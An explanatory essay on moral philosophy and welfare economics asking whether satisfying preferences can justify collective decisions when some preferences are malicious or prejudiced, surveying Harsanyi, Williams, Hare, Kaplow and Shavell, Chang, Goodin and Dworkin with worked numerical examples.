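# Can satisfying people's preferences justify collective decisions when some of those preferences are harmful?

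## What it means to decide by preferences, and which preferences are harmful

Many theories in moral philosophy and welfare economics hold that a group should do whatever best satisfies its members' preferences. This is attractive because nobody has to decide for others what is good for them. But some people want others to suffer, to move away or to stop doing things that concern nobody else, and some want things that will harm themselves. A group that counts these preferences along with the rest may endorse decisions that most people would otherwise call wrong.

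Some philosophers and economists would count every preference, including harmful ones. Others would exclude certain preferences or replace them with what the person would want on reflection, and still others would base collective decisions on something other than preferences. Their arguments rely on a few technical terms, most of them from economics.

### The basic terms

A preference is a person's ranking of one outcome above another, for whatever reason. A woman who would rather see a library than a car park on her street corner has a preference, whether she loves books, dislikes traffic or wants to annoy the man who hopes to build the car park. People also have preferences about things outside their own lives, such as their neighbours' hedges or wars on other continents.

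Aggregation means combining many people's preferences into one collective ranking or choice by a fixed rule, such as majority voting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* traces the study of such rules from Condorcet and Borda, in eighteenth-century France, to the American economist Kenneth Arrow. Arrow proved that no rule for turning people's rankings of three or more alternatives into a collective ranking can meet five conditions at once, though each seems reasonable. The economist Amartya Sen concluded that rankings alone contain too little information for a satisfactory social choice. For example, rankings can show that Ann prefers a library and Bob prefers a car park, but not whether the library matters more to Ann than the car park does to Bob.

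Economists use a number called utility to record how strongly a person prefers something. As Chang (2000) notes in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, they generally define utility as the satisfaction of a person's preferences, whereas the nineteenth-century utilitarians meant pleasure. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) explains how utility can be measured with gambles, using fruit as an example. Suppose someone likes bananas best and coconuts least, so we assign the banana a utility of 1 and the coconut 0. We then offer him a choice between a strawberry for certain and a lottery ticket that yields a banana if he wins and a coconut if he loses. If he is indifferent when the chance of winning is 50%, his utility for the strawberry is 0.5. If he is indifferent when the chance is 10%, it is 0.1. This procedure doesn't show that his 0.5 is as large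 as anybody else's.

A social welfare function is a rule that ranks outcomes for a whole society, usually based on its members' utilities. The economist John Harsanyi recounts in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955) that his fellow economist Abram Bergson recommended this general notion and left the function's form to the ethical judgments of whoever uses it. A user might, for example, add up the utilities or consider only the worst-off member's.

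Both of those users are welfarists, who hold that the goodness of an outcome depends only on how much utility each person has in it. Sen (1979), in *Equality of What?*, distinguishes welfarism from utilitarianism, the special case in which goodness is the sum of the utilities. Under the weak Pareto principle, a much milder commitment, one outcome is collectively better than another if everyone prefers it. Under a strong version, one person's preference is enough if nobody has the opposite preference. Few people would reject a unanimous preference, but neither version applies in most political disputes, because somebody objects.

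### Harsanyi's theorem

Unanimity settles very little by itself. Harsanyi (1955) showed that it settles a great deal when one adds a demand for consistency about risk.

He assumed that each member of society ranks outcomes, and gambles over outcomes, rationally; that the ranking from society's point of view is rational in the same sense; and that society is indifferent between two prospects whenever every member is. "Rational" here means satisfying the axioms of expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under risk. A person who satisfies them can compare any two prospects and never ranks prospects in a circle. Adding the same chance of a third prospect to both sides of a comparison does not change which side the person prefers, and the person regards no prospect as so good or so bad that no odds could balance it.

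It follows that society's ranking must take this form:

W = a₁·u₁ + a₂·u₂ + ... + aₙ·uₙ

Here W is social welfare, n is the number of people, u₁ is the first person's utility, and a₁ is the fixed weight on that utility, with the same notation for everyone else. Social welfare is a weighted sum of individual utilities, and society ranks one prospect above another exactly when the expected value of that sum is higher under the first.

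The result is striking because none of the assumptions involves adding people's utilities together. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk attribute the addition to the arithmetic of probability, since the expected utility of a gamble is already a sum of utilities multiplied by their probabilities. The 1955 assumption about indifference allows weights that are zero or negative. In a later essay, included in Sen and Williams's *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982), Harsanyi assumed instead that a prospect is better whenever at least one person prefers it and nobody prefers the alternative, which requires every weight to be positive. He also added an axiom of equal treatment, which makes the weights equal and turns W into the utilitarian's sum.

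Giving people's utilities equal weight means little without a common scale for comparing them. Sen and the economist John Weymark also objected that utilities derived from preferences over gambles may not measure well-being. Suppose that utility is the square root of well-being. Two people with 5 units of well-being each then have a higher sum of utilities (about 4.5) than one person with 10 units and another with none (about 3.2), although total well-being is the same in both cases. Maximising the sum of utilities would therefore not be the same as maximising total well-being, which is what utilitarianism usually means. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, replies that the word "well-being" probably didn't refer to any single quantity before decision theory, so the dispute is largely about words.

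For harmful preferences, the more important gap is that the theorem does not settle which preferences go into the u's. A person's utility function represents his whole ranking. If he prefers that his neighbour lose her job, his utility function includes that preference. The axioms of rationality do not exclude a sadist, because his preferences can be consistent, even over gambles. Someone who first removes the sadist's cruel preferences and then applies the theorem also gets a weighted sum, as long as the amended rankings are still consistent. The theorem therefore supports adding utilities whether or not they include cruel preferences. In the later essay, Harsanyi left sadism, envy, resentment and malice out of the sum, but he needed a separate argument to do so.

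### What "ground" can mean

People who say preferences justify collective decisions may mean that satisfying preferences makes a decision good, that preferences are evidence of what is good, or that consulting preferences makes a decision legitimate. Harmful preferences raise a different problem for each claim.

On one view, satisfying preferences is what makes a decision good. Harsanyi held a version of this view, which he called preference autonomy. He thought a person's own wants are the only ultimate criterion of what is good or bad for that person. If so, satisfying the sadist looks like a real gain to be weighed against the victim's loss, and anyone who wants to ignore that gain has to explain why. Greaves points out that the theorem does not depend on this view. Each individual ranking can be read as a record of what is better for that person, whatever makes it better, and the mathematics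 stays the same. On that reading, satisfying a hostile preference adds to the sum only if it does the person who holds it some good.

Preferences may instead matter as evidence. People usually know more about their own lives than a planner does, so their wants are a fair guide to what would be good for them. Condorcet's jury theorem, which concerns votes on a question of fact, shows when combining such evidence helps. If voters judge independently and each is right more often than not, the majority is right more often than any one of them, and its reliability rises towards certainty as the group grows. With three voters who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right 64.8% of the time. But if each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 35.2% of the time, and a larger electorate does worse still. A shared prejudice could make voters this unreliable, and it would also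 make their votes depend on one another, which breaks another of Condorcet's assumptions. Someone who treats preferences purely as evidence loses nothing by ignoring a prejudiced one, because it is unreliable.

The claim about legitimacy is that consulting people gives even the losers reason to accept the result, and the argument for it concerns the procedure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out a theorem that Kenneth May proved in 1952: for a choice between two options, majority rule is the only rule that works for every combination of votes, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and responds positively when voters change sides. Under these conditions, a spiteful vote counts the same as any other. Someone who defends majority rule this way can consistently call a council's vote to close a hostel for refugees both legitimate and a disgrace, but cannot infer from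 the vote that closing the hostel was good.

### Kinds of harmful preference

A harmful preference, in the broadest sense, is a want whose satisfaction damages its holder or someone else. Chang writes about "objectionable" preferences, meaning mainly racist and malicious ones. The broad class also includes wants that nobody would condemn.

- Some wants damage the person who has them. A man with a bad chest wants another cigarette.
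- Malicious preferences are wants for another person's suffering or loss as such. An office worker hopes that a colleague will miss a promotion for which he himself never applied.
- Prejudiced preferences are directed against people as members of a group. A homeowner wants no family of a certain religion in his street, whoever they may be.
- Meddlesome preferences are about choices that concern only someone else. In an example from Sen and Williams, Mr A does not want to read a certain book, but wants even more strongly that Ms B should not read it.
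- Ordinary wants may hurt others only as a side effect. A commuter wants to drive to work, and a child who lives beside the road breathes the exhaust.

One can tell the commuter from the malicious office worker by imagining the harm gone and everything else unchanged. Give the commuter an engine without fumes and he is as content as before. Give the colleague her promotion and the office worker has lost the very thing he wanted. Prejudice often lies between the two. The homeowner may bear the family no particular ill will and would be satisfied if they decided of their own accord to live somewhere pleasant a mile away, but as long as they want his street he can have his wish only at their expense. Mr A is in a similar position, since he would be delighted if Ms B simply lost interest in the book. Sen and Williams remark that the greater strength of his wish about her reading need not make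 it morally more important than his wish about his own, because his own reading is something he may be taken to have a right to decide and hers is not. (Sen built his liberal paradox, a conflict between such rights and the Pareto principle, on a case of this type.)

Side effects are the easiest of these for a utilitarian to handle. The child's illness counts as a loss and the commuter's convenience as a gain, and the utilitarian weighs one against the other. The smoker's case is harder because the person who wants to smoke is also the person harmed. Harsanyi thought it makes sense to call a want bad for the person who has it only if it conflicts with that person's own preferences at some deeper level. With malice and prejudice, the question is whether the gain from satisfying the preference should count at all.

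### The hated minority, the expelled neighbour and the torturer

Bernard Williams gave the best-known statement of that doubt in his half of Smart and Williams (1973), *Utilitarianism for and against*. He imagined a society with a small racial minority whose presence is neutral or mildly beneficial, apart from other people's feelings about it. The other citizens are so prejudiced that they find the sight of these people, and even knowing they are there, very disagreeable. Programmes to change the majority's feelings would be slow and would probably fail. Somebody proposes to remove the minority. Williams thought a utilitarian calculation might well favour the proposal, especially if the minority were very small and the majority very severely prejudiced.

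Williams asked whether a utilitarian should count the discomfort of prejudiced people "merely as such". He did not deny that a utilitarian should consider what prejudice leads to, such as bad treatment of the minority. But he gave a utilitarian reason for not counting the discomfort itself. Because the minority does no harm, the aversion is irrational by utilitarian standards, and a thorough utilitarian who noticed it in himself would try to discount it. It would be odd for him to then give it full weight in his fellow citizens. A utilitarian who prides himself on taking people as they are can reply that discomfort is unpleasant whatever its cause. Williams knew that this was the classical doctrine, and his case shows that it requires counting the discomfort of the prejudiced.

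Suppose that expelling one person lowers that person's utility by 100 units and raises each hostile neighbour's by 1, on a common scale and with equal weights. With n neighbours, expulsion changes the total by n − 100, so it increases the total once there are more than 100 neighbours, even though each gains only a hundredth of what the victim loses. Other figures only change the threshold. If each neighbour gains a hundredth of a unit, it takes 10,001 neighbours, and if the victim's utility instead has five times the weight of anyone else's, it takes 501. Chang makes the general point that for any given intensity of satisfaction and any given amount of suffering, there is some ratio of persecutors to victims at which the persecutors' satisfaction outweighs the victims' suffering.

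Other rules do not obviously do better. In a majority vote on whether to expel the person, two hostile neighbours can outvote the victim, because each vote counts equally however strongly the voter feels. A rule that ranks outcomes by the position of the worst-off person gives more protection against a large hostile group. Suppose expulsion would lower the victim from 150 units to 50 and raise every neighbour from 60 to 61. The lowest level would be 60 without the expulsion and 50 with it, so the rule forbids the expulsion even if there are a million neighbours. But if one of those neighbours is miserable, at 10 units, and would rise to 11, the same rule favours expulsion because expelling the victim would raise the lowest level.

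Sen's comparison of redistribution with torture shows why changing the formula is not enough. Chang retells it as a choice among three states of a two-person society in which person 1 is the poorer. The utilities in the table are illustrative.

| State | What happens | Person 1 | Person 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | Nothing changes | 3 | 12 | 15 |
| y | The government moves some of person 2's wealth to person 1 | 8 | 9 | 17 |
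| z | The government lets person 1 torture person 2, and person 1 enjoys it | 8 | 9 | 17 |

A utilitarian prefers both y and z to x. More importantly, every welfarist must judge y and z equally good, because each person has the same utility in both states. This is true whether the welfarist adds up the utilities, looks only at the lowest or uses a more elaborate method. Anyone who thinks z would be worse than y therefore believes that something besides utility affects how good an outcome is, even if they doubt that torture would ever reduce its victim's utility by exactly as much as a tax.

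The philosopher John Rawls held that pleasure in other people's deprivation is wrong in itself, so nobody has any claim to it. Sen replied that a person can reject welfarism while believing much less than this. They can disregard such pleasures without condemning them. They can even grant that the torturer's enjoyment has some value, as long as they give it less weight than an equally intense enjoyment of food or work, because a welfarist may weigh pleasures only by their intensity, not by their source.

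## The case for counting every preference

A welfarist can respond to Sen's comparison of torture with taxation by accepting that the two are equally good and attributing the urge to disagree to moral habits that serve people well in ordinary life. Several utilitarians have argued this way. They hold that every preference counts in proportion to its strength, including cruel ones, and that counting the cruel ones would hardly ever lead to cruel decisions.

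### Why a cruel want might count

J. J. C. Smart, in the first half of Smart and Williams, tried to separate cruelty from its effects. He imagined a universe with a single inhabitant, who falsely believes that other beings exist and are in terrible pain, and who delights in the thought. He preferred this universe to an empty one, and to one whose only inhabitant has the same false belief but grieves over it. The sadist is happy and has nobody to harm, and on Smart's view pleasures are bad only when they hurt the person who has them or somebody else.

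Smart admitted that most people will still recoil from the sadist. He compared them to a child who gets an electric shock with every taste of cheese and comes to find cheese itself disgusting. Real sadists almost always do harm, so people come to find sadism itself disgusting. The word "bad" adds to the confusion because it can express dislike of a thing or of what it leads to. Smart thought we would feel better disposed towards sadists if some odd law of psychology made all their plots backfire and do good.

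Smart's example is about pleasure, so it gives less support to counting every preference. The deluded sadist wants other beings to suffer, but no other beings exist, so he does not get what he wants, however much he enjoys himself. His universe therefore contains something good on a theory that counts enjoyment, but not on one that counts only whether people get what they want. Extending Smart's conclusion to preferences requires the further claim that fulfilling a cruel wish does its holder some good, apart from any pleasure he takes in it.

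The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare argued from equality instead. In an essay that Chang discusses, he began from the premise that we should give "equal weight, impartially, to the equal interests of everybody". If two people want opposite things equally strongly, neither has the better claim, and discounting one person's preference because of its content looks like counting that person for less than others. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart similarly objected to proposals to ignore what people want for others, calling this "undercounting".

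Excluding harmful preferences would also require somebody to choose which ones to ignore. A British planner in the 1950s who was free to exclude objectionable preferences might well have started with those of gay men. A planner who has to count every preference cannot impose personal taste in this way, but would also have had to weigh the public's disgust at gay men against their freedom. Counting every preference therefore prevents officials from disregarding a minority's preferences, but it allows a hostile majority to outweigh them.

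Chang doubts that Hare's premise settles whether malicious preferences should count. One can give equal weight to equal interests and still ask whether a wish to see someone suffer is the same kind of interest as a wish for food. A rule that ignored everyone's malicious wants would still treat all persons equally. Hare needs to show that all wants should be treated equally, which does not obviously follow from treating all persons equally.

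### Hare's two levels of moral thinking

Hare conceded that if a Nazi's desire not to have Jews around were intense enough to outweigh all the suffering that removing them would cause, society ought to satisfy it. But he added that no actual Nazi had a desire that intense. He thought critics used such "fantastic cases" as a trick to make the utilitarian look like a moral monster.

This reply relies on Hare's distinction between intuitive and critical thinking. At the intuitive level, people follow fairly simple principles, such as a ban on persecuting anyone. They need principles they can teach to children and apply under stress, when they are short of time and tempted to make exceptions in their own favour. At the critical level, a person has ample time and complete knowledge of the facts, and looks for the right answer in a specific case by giving everyone's preferences their due weight.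 We also use critical thinking to choose which simple principles to teach.

The distinction lets Hare approve of our horror at the Nazi example without accepting it as evidence. A good upbringing should produce that horror, because the principle behind it gives the right answer in nearly every case anyone will meet. But nobody designed the principle for a world in which Nazis have desires of superhuman intensity, so it carries little authority there. Chang replies that Hare has shown only that our intuitions could be mistaken in strange cases, not that they are mistaken in this one. Someone with all the facts and plenty of time to think might still conclude that the Nazi's desire deserves no weight. To rule that out, Hare would have to assume that only the strength of desires matters in critical thinking, which is the point in dispute.

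Hare's second defence concerns the future. He thought it better in practice to push institutions towards the abandonment of harmful desires and hope that the people who have them will change. Kaplow and Shavell, two Harvard scholars of law and economics, take a similar view. In *Notions of Fairness Versus the Pareto Principle* (2000), they argue that legal policies should depend only on their effects on people's well-being. In a longer work from the same year, which Chang cites, they expected a sadist's gain to fall short of everyone else's loss. They added that a policy that frustrates people's current preferences may change those preferences and so raise welfare in the long run.

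Some invented figures show how this could work. Suppose a town refuses to expel a family. Hostile residents lose 150 units of utility in the first year, while the family gains 100 units a year, so the refusal lowers total utility in the first year. But suppose also that the hostility fades as people get used to their neighbours, and the residents' losses shrink by a fifth each year, to 120, then 96 and so on. By the end of the sixth year, the residents have lost about 553 units and the family has gained 600, and the gap keeps widening.

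But if the hostility never fades, the residents lose 150 units every year, and the sum always favours expulsion. Chang finds it implausible that the wrongness of genocide depends on how many people are prejudiced, and no more plausible that it depends on whether their prejudice can change. Even if we learned that a majority's hatred was permanent, we would still oppose a policy of acting on it.

### Numbers and close decisions

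Hare's remark about actual Nazis concerns the strength of a desire, but large numbers can make up for weak desires, as in the case of the expelled neighbour. Harsanyi objected to Hare in 1988 that if the ratio of Nazis to Jews were large enough, killing all the Jews would maximise utility. Hare answered that a ratio that large would also be unrealistic. Chang disagrees, given the ethnic hatreds in the actual world, especially when there are very few victims.

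In a whole country, expelling a minority can raise the total even if each hostile person gains very little. Suppose five million people want a community of 500 to leave, which makes 10,000 hostile people for each victim. Expulsion then raises the total if each hostile person gains more than a ten-thousandth of what a victim loses. If being driven out is as bad as losing ten years of ordinary contentment, a ten-thousandth of that is less than nine hours. Even a citizen who isn't a fanatic could get nine hours' contentment, spread over a lifetime, from the departure of people he dislikes.

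A utilitarian can reply that the sum so far leaves out fear. When a government expels 500 people, many others may wonder whether they are next, and this fear grows with the population just as the hostile satisfaction does. The reply is persuasive when the victims resemble many other citizens, but less so when they are so distinctive that hardly anyone else feels threatened, and majorities have often singled out such people.

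Chang also gives examples that don't depend on extraordinary desires or ratios. He asks whether racist preferences should count in favour of segregation, xenophobic ones in favour of immigration limits, trade barriers or the use of force abroad, and homophobic ones in favour of discriminatory laws. When a decision is close, a little prejudice can change the result. Suppose that a bus line between two neighbourhoods would cost taxpayers 100 units and benefit passengers by 110, so it is worth building. Now suppose that some residents of one neighbourhood dislike the ethnic group living in the other and would lose 20 units from their visits. If this dislike counts, total losses rise to 120 and the city should not build the line.

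Hare could reply that critical thinking might recommend a rule that officials give prejudice no weight. Officials who tried to measure prejudice would often get it wrong, and people who knew that their hostility counted would have a reason to exaggerate it. American law contains such a rule. In *Palmore v. Sidoti* (1984), which Chang cites, the Supreme Court held that a state could not deny a divorced mother custody of her child because she had married a man of another race. Private biases might be beyond the law's reach, the Court said, but "the law cannot, directly or indirectly, give them effect".

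This is probably Hare's best answer, since it protects the minority in practice. But on this answer, the 20 units of dislike still count against the bus line, and officials ignore them only because they would measure them badly. If officials could measure people's hostility reliably, they would have much less reason to ignore it.

### How common malicious wants are

Hare and his critics argued about how strong and how common cruel wants are without measuring either. Economists have since tried to measure both, using small sums of money. In *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?*, Daniel Zizzo and Andrew Oswald (2001) put participants into anonymous groups of four. Participants placed bets to win money, and the experimenters gave some of them an undeserved advantage. Everyone could then pay to "burn" other people's money, at a price between about 2% and 25% of the sum destroyed.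 Nearly two-thirds burned something, although they could gain no money by it.

Envy and a sense of injustice seem to explain part of this. Richer participants lost more to burning, and many burners, especially those who had started at a disadvantage, appeared to care whether the others deserved their money. Klaus Abbink and Abdolkarim Sadrieh (2009), in *The pleasure of being nasty*, removed most such motives in their joy-of-destruction game. Two players each received money, and each could destroy some of the other's at no cost and for no benefit. When victims could tell who was responsible, players destroyed money in fewer than one decision in ten. They did so in almost 40% of decisions when chance might also destroy some of the money, so that a victim could not tell whether the other player was to blame.

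Circumstances also matter. In *Resource scarcity and antisocial behavior*, Prediger, Vollan and Herrmann (2014) ran a version of the game with livestock herders in two neighbouring areas of Namibia. Herders from the area with poorer pasture were nearly twice as likely to destroy another person's money.

All these experiments involve small stakes, and some participants may have destroyed money mainly because the game offered little else to do. They are better evidence of how widespread mild spite is than of how intense it can become. Someone who pays 25 pence to destroy a stranger's pound values the destruction at 25 pence or more. This fits Hare's view that one person's malice rarely outweighs the harm to the victim. But the argument from numbers requires only weak spite that many people share. If five people would each pay 25 pence to see the same pound destroyed, their combined satisfaction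 is worth at least £1.25, on the rough assumption that money measures utility equally well for everyone.

### Kaplow and Shavell's theorem

Another defence of counting every preference doesn't depend on how much malice there is. In *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle*, Kaplow and Shavell (2001) argued that anyone who gives weight to something besides utility must sometimes reject an outcome that everybody prefers. A rule that discounts cruel preferences gives weight to something besides utility, because it weights preferences by what they are for as well as by how strong they are.

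Let W be a rule that gives every possible state of the world a number, with higher numbers for better states. The proof has four steps.

1. Suppose that W depends on something besides utilities. Then there must be two states, which Kaplow and Shavell call Fair and Unfair, in which each person has the same utility but W(Fair) is greater than W(Unfair). If no such pair existed, anyone who knew people's utilities could work out the whole ranking without further information, and W would be welfarist after all.
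2. Take some good that everybody wants more of, and add a small amount of it, ε, to each person's share in Unfair. Call the result Unfair-II. Everybody prefers Unfair-II to Unfair.
3. Assume that W is continuous in this good, which means that a small enough change in people's shares makes as small a change in W as one likes. Because W(Fair) is greater than W(Unfair) by some definite amount, there is an ε so small that W(Fair) is still greater than W(Unfair-II).
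4. Everybody is indifferent between Fair and Unfair and prefers Unfair-II to Unfair. So everybody prefers Unfair-II to Fair, yet W ranks Fair higher. This violates the weak Pareto principle.

Sen's torture case shows how the theorem applies to someone who thinks cruelty matters in itself. Taxation and torture both left the two people with 8 and 9 units of utility, a sum of 17. Suppose a rule adds up utilities and subtracts 5 for torture, so taxation scores 17 and torture 12. If the torture state also includes a treat worth 0.1 units to each person, the utilities become 8.1 and 9.1 and its score rises to 12.2. The rule still ranks taxation higher, although both people, including the victim, would prefer the torture with the treat. The theorem applies only to cases like this, in which the victim also prefers the cruel option.

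Kaplow and Shavell offer a simpler argument for symmetric cases, where a policy affects everyone's prospects in the same way. If fairness recommends policy A but overall well-being is higher under policy B, everyone is better off under B, because everyone's share is the same. This argument does not require continuity. They think the argument is especially important because the Golden Rule, Kant's categorical imperative and choice behind a "veil of ignorance" all ask people to judge principles as if everyone were in the same position.

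The symmetric argument can favour persecution. Suppose 102 people know that one of them will be picked by lot and that the other 101 will come to hate that person. If they expel the victim, the victim loses 100 units and each of the others gains 1. Before the draw, a policy of expulsion offers each person an expected gain of 1/102 of a unit, so all of them prefer it, though the victim will object once the lots are drawn.

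### Putting unanimity first

Chang replied that the theorem depends on an unreasonable view of fairness. People invoke fairness to decide who should give way when their interests conflict. If everybody prefers one option, there is no conflict to settle. A theory can therefore give the Pareto principle priority over its other principles.

He describes a procedure for doing this. It starts with a fairness rule, such as one that adds up preferences but ignores malicious and meddlesome ones. Everyone has a right to the option this rule ranks highest. If there is nothing that everybody prefers to that option, the group chooses it. Otherwise, the group keeps only the options that everybody prefers to it, applies the fairness rule to those, and repeats the process until no unanimous improvement remains.

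Chang tests this on a version of Sen's example about the book. One man is a prude who would rather not read it, and the other would enjoy it. But each cares more about the other's reading than about his own. The prude hates the thought of the second man enjoying the book, and the second man would love to see the prude shocked by it, so both prefer that the prude read it. Chang adds a fixed amount of wealth to divide, and supposes that the second man maliciously wants the prude to be worse off. Chang's fairness rule starts with the second man reading the book and the wealth divided equally. It then allows the change to the prude reading the book, because both men prefer it, but keeps the division equal. A utilitarian who counted every preference would also have the prude read the book, but would then take some of his money to satisfy the second man's malice.

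The theorem does not apply to Chang's procedure, because the procedure is not continuous. Once Unfair-II is even slightly better than Fair for everybody, it jumps above Fair in the ranking. Kaplow and Shavell answered that such a theory gives fairness only infinitesimal weight, since a saving of a billionth of a cent per person could override any amount of unfairness. If Chang capped the weight of fairness relative to costs, even at a trillion to one, their proof would apply again.

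They are right about how the procedure treats unanimous choices, but a person can have a strong right and be free to give it up for very little. A woman may sell her house for a pound more than it is worth to her, but that doesn't mean her right to refuse was worth only a pound. Chang makes a similar point about a policy change that benefits everyone, one of them by only a penny. If that person lost a penny instead, they would be making a sacrifice for other people's preferences, which would raise a question of fairness. The procedure would let the 102 people agree to expulsion before they drew lots, but it would protect an already known victim who objected.

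Chang also points out that other respectable theories fail the continuity test. One is the rule that ranks outcomes by how well off the worst-off person is, with the next worst-off used only to break a tie. That rule depends only on utilities, so the test excludes some forms of welfarism too.

Another drawback of his procedure is that its ranking of two options can depend on what else is available. Suppose the second man can't read the language of the book. Then either the prude reads it or nobody does, and the fairness rule ranks nobody reading it higher because the prude doesn't want to read it. If the second man then finds a dictionary, he can read the book himself, and the prude would rather read it than let the second man read it. The procedure now ranks the prude reading the book above nobody reading it, although neither option has changed. Chang accepts this because the prude has a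 reason to give up his right only when the second man might read the book.

This breaks a condition that theorists call independence. Kaplow and Shavell treat their version of it as part of logical consistency: a person who ranks X above Y and Y above Z may not rank Z above X. Chang's rankings obey that rule within any fixed set of options and reverse only when the set changes. In his reply, *The Possibility of a Fair Paretian* (2000), Chang concludes that the theorem covers only non-welfarist theories that satisfy both independence and continuity.

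Marc Fleurbaey, Bertil Tungodden and Chang objected in 2003 that Kaplow and Shavell's proof concerns only a single society whose members have fixed preferences. Kaplow and Shavell (2004) agreed that extending it across societies would require further assumptions. They thought this irrelevant to their purpose, because ordinary ideas of fairness, such as the demand that a punishment fit the crime, already depend on information besides utility within a single society.

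Woo (2018) also found the continuity assumption problematic, and rebuilt the theorem on a weaker condition called proximity preservation, which prevents a ranking from magnifying small errors. Such errors expose the weakest part of Chang's proposal, because a victim loses the protection that fairness gave if an official wrongly believes that everybody slightly prefers some option. Chang had already answered an earlier appeal to such errors. He argued that in the ideal case of complete information, a tiny difference may justifiably decide whether someone gives up a right. In practice, when information is incomplete, officials should usually follow the fairness rule alone and depart from it only when they can readily identify a unanimous improvement.

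Such improvements are rare in a large population, because somebody nearly always objects. Kaplow and Shavell make objections even more likely by counting people's "tastes for fairness" among their preferences. One citizen who would rather live in a society without torture would break the unanimity in the torture example. Kaplow and Shavell reply that this rarity does not matter, because the theorem is about which principles a person can consistently hold.

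The theorem requires W to depend only on utilities but does not specify how, so a society need not give every preference equal weight. In a footnote, Kaplow and Shavell note that their framework formally allows a society to give less to Jill "because her preferences are objectionable", although they think the spirit of their arguments would rule out many such schemes. A requirement to weigh her preferences equally needs another premise, such as Hare's about equal interests.

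## Leaving harmful preferences out of the count

Someone who rejects Hare's premise about equal interests can still add up utilities but leave some out. The political theorist Robert Goodin named this "laundering preferences". *Utilitarianism as a public philosophy* (1995) describes two points at which a society can block a cruel decision. An output filter rules out certain decisions, however many people want them. A constitutional right against expulsion is an output filter, because it forbids a council to expel a family even if the total of everybody's wishes favours it. An input filter removes certain wants before anyone adds them up, so the neighbours' wish to be rid of the family is never counted.

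Most countries rely on rights to protect minorities, but Goodin thinks rights come too late. If a government weighs the majority's contempt and then finds that a right prevents it from acting, it has still treated that contempt as a reason to expel people. He thinks this is humiliating in itself.

Goodin knew of few institutions that filter inputs. The rules of the American Congress forbid members to abuse or ridicule one another in debate, and he proposed extending this protection to citizens, so that no legislator could give an openly racist reason for a bill in the chamber. Legislators could still vote as their constituents wished. Racist bills might therefore pass anyway, as Goodin admitted, and the rule would do nothing to keep the family in its house. He conceded that it would be little more than a polite fiction, but thought even a fiction could protect people's self-respect.

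### Reasons from within people's own wants

Goodin hoped to justify input filters without appealing to any ideal that people don't already hold. Some of his reasons concern people who are mistaken about what they want or who wish they wanted something else. These reasons justify excluding a cruel preference only if its holder would disown it on reflection.

Goodin also argues that a sadist enjoys kicking a man more than kicking a dog only because society recognises that a man has greater dignity. The sadist's pleasure therefore depends on public respect for his victims, and Goodin concludes that officials serve the sadist's deeper preferences by upholding that respect. But the sadist only needs other people to regard his victims as human, and they can do that while letting him kick them. The argument is weaker still against neighbours who just want a family gone, since their satisfaction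 doesn't depend on anyone's dignity.

Another of Goodin's reasons is a bargain in which each person gives up the wish to interfere with others on condition that the others do the same. A Catholic and a Protestant who might each find themselves in a minority one day have good reason to agree. Goodin concedes that the bargain fails for a "persistent minority" whose restraint the majority will never need, as when 500 people live among five million who have little to fear from them.

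The economist Felix Bierbrauer finds a similar limit when he discusses Sen's prude in *Harry Potter and the Welfare of the Willfully Blinded*. He observes that a liberal prude may be annoyed by another man's reading and still not want his annoyance to count as a reason for censorship, while an illiberal prude does want it to count. A filter that relies on people's consent therefore removes the preferences of tolerant people and keeps those of intolerant people.

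Goodin's last argument, which does not depend on what the sadist wants, is that we have some reason for choosing to make decisions by adding up preferences, and that reason may limit which preferences we can add. He took the idea from Harsanyi.

### The argument from goodwill

Harsanyi thought that all our moral commitments to other people rest on general goodwill and human sympathy. We care whether a stranger gets what he wants because we wish him well. But wishing him well cannot oblige us to help him hurt someone else out of malice, because we should wish the victim well too. If goodwill is the reason for counting people's preferences, malicious preferences should not be counted.

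Harsanyi excludes only a person's harmful preferences. In his view, a sadist still belongs to the moral community, "but not with his whole personality". The sadist's wants for food, company and medical care count as much as anyone's, which weakens Hare's complaint that excluding harmful preferences treats some people as less than equal.

It is less clear that the argument reduces the weight of malice to zero. A kind person might feel some sympathy for a frustrated bully and still think that the victim's claim is much stronger. Harsanyi says that goodwill creates no obligation to help the bully, but it could still provide a weak reason to help, which the victim's suffering would nearly always outweigh. In Smart's universe, the deluded sadist has no victims, so goodwill towards him doesn't conflict with goodwill towards anyone else. The argument is most convincing when one person's preference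 can be satisfied only by harming someone else.

Harsanyi also lacked a general test for which wants to exclude. He listed sadism, envy, resentment and malice. In a footnote he regretted that the German philosopher Leonard Nelson, who had distinguished legitimate from illegitimate interests, gave no clear criterion for telling them apart. Harsanyi thought a satisfactory criterion would be a major step forward. The lack of one matters for prejudice, because if the homeowner who wants no family of a certain religion on his street bears them no ill will, it isn't obvious that any of these four motives applies to him.

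By 1988 Harsanyi had adopted a broader rule. Chang reports that in *Problems with act-utilitarianism and with malevolent preferences* Harsanyi endorsed excluding all external preferences, including kind ones. The term and the rule came from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin.

### Personal and external preferences

Dworkin called a preference personal if it is for one's own enjoyment of goods or opportunities, and external if it is about which goods and opportunities other people get. In his example of a state law school that excludes black applicants, a white applicant may favour segregation because it improves his own chance of a place, which is a personal preference. He may also favour it because he has contempt for black people and dislikes racial mixing, which is an external preference. Dworkin also counted as external the wish to ban contraception as immoral, and a white man's greater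 pleasure in the success of other white people, even if he wishes nobody harm.

Dworkin's distinction between personal and external preferences depends on what a preference is about, not on whether it is harmful. He counts the white applicant's wish for less competition, although it hurts the applicants whom the school rejects, and excludes a stranger's kind wish for those applicants to succeed. Chang notes that Dworkin never said what counts as a "good". If the pleasure of living in a segregated society were a good, every external preference would also be a personal one, so Dworkin must have had something narrower in mind, perhaps a person's own sensory or physical experiences.

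His first argument for ignoring external preferences was that including them is a form of double counting. Suppose Ann and Bob want the last place at a law school equally strongly, and ten people who will never study there would like Ann to have it because they approve of people like her. If their wishes count, Ann gets the place because other people have more respect or affection for her, even though Bob's claim is as strong as hers. Dworkin thought this corrupts the equality that makes utilitarianism attractive.

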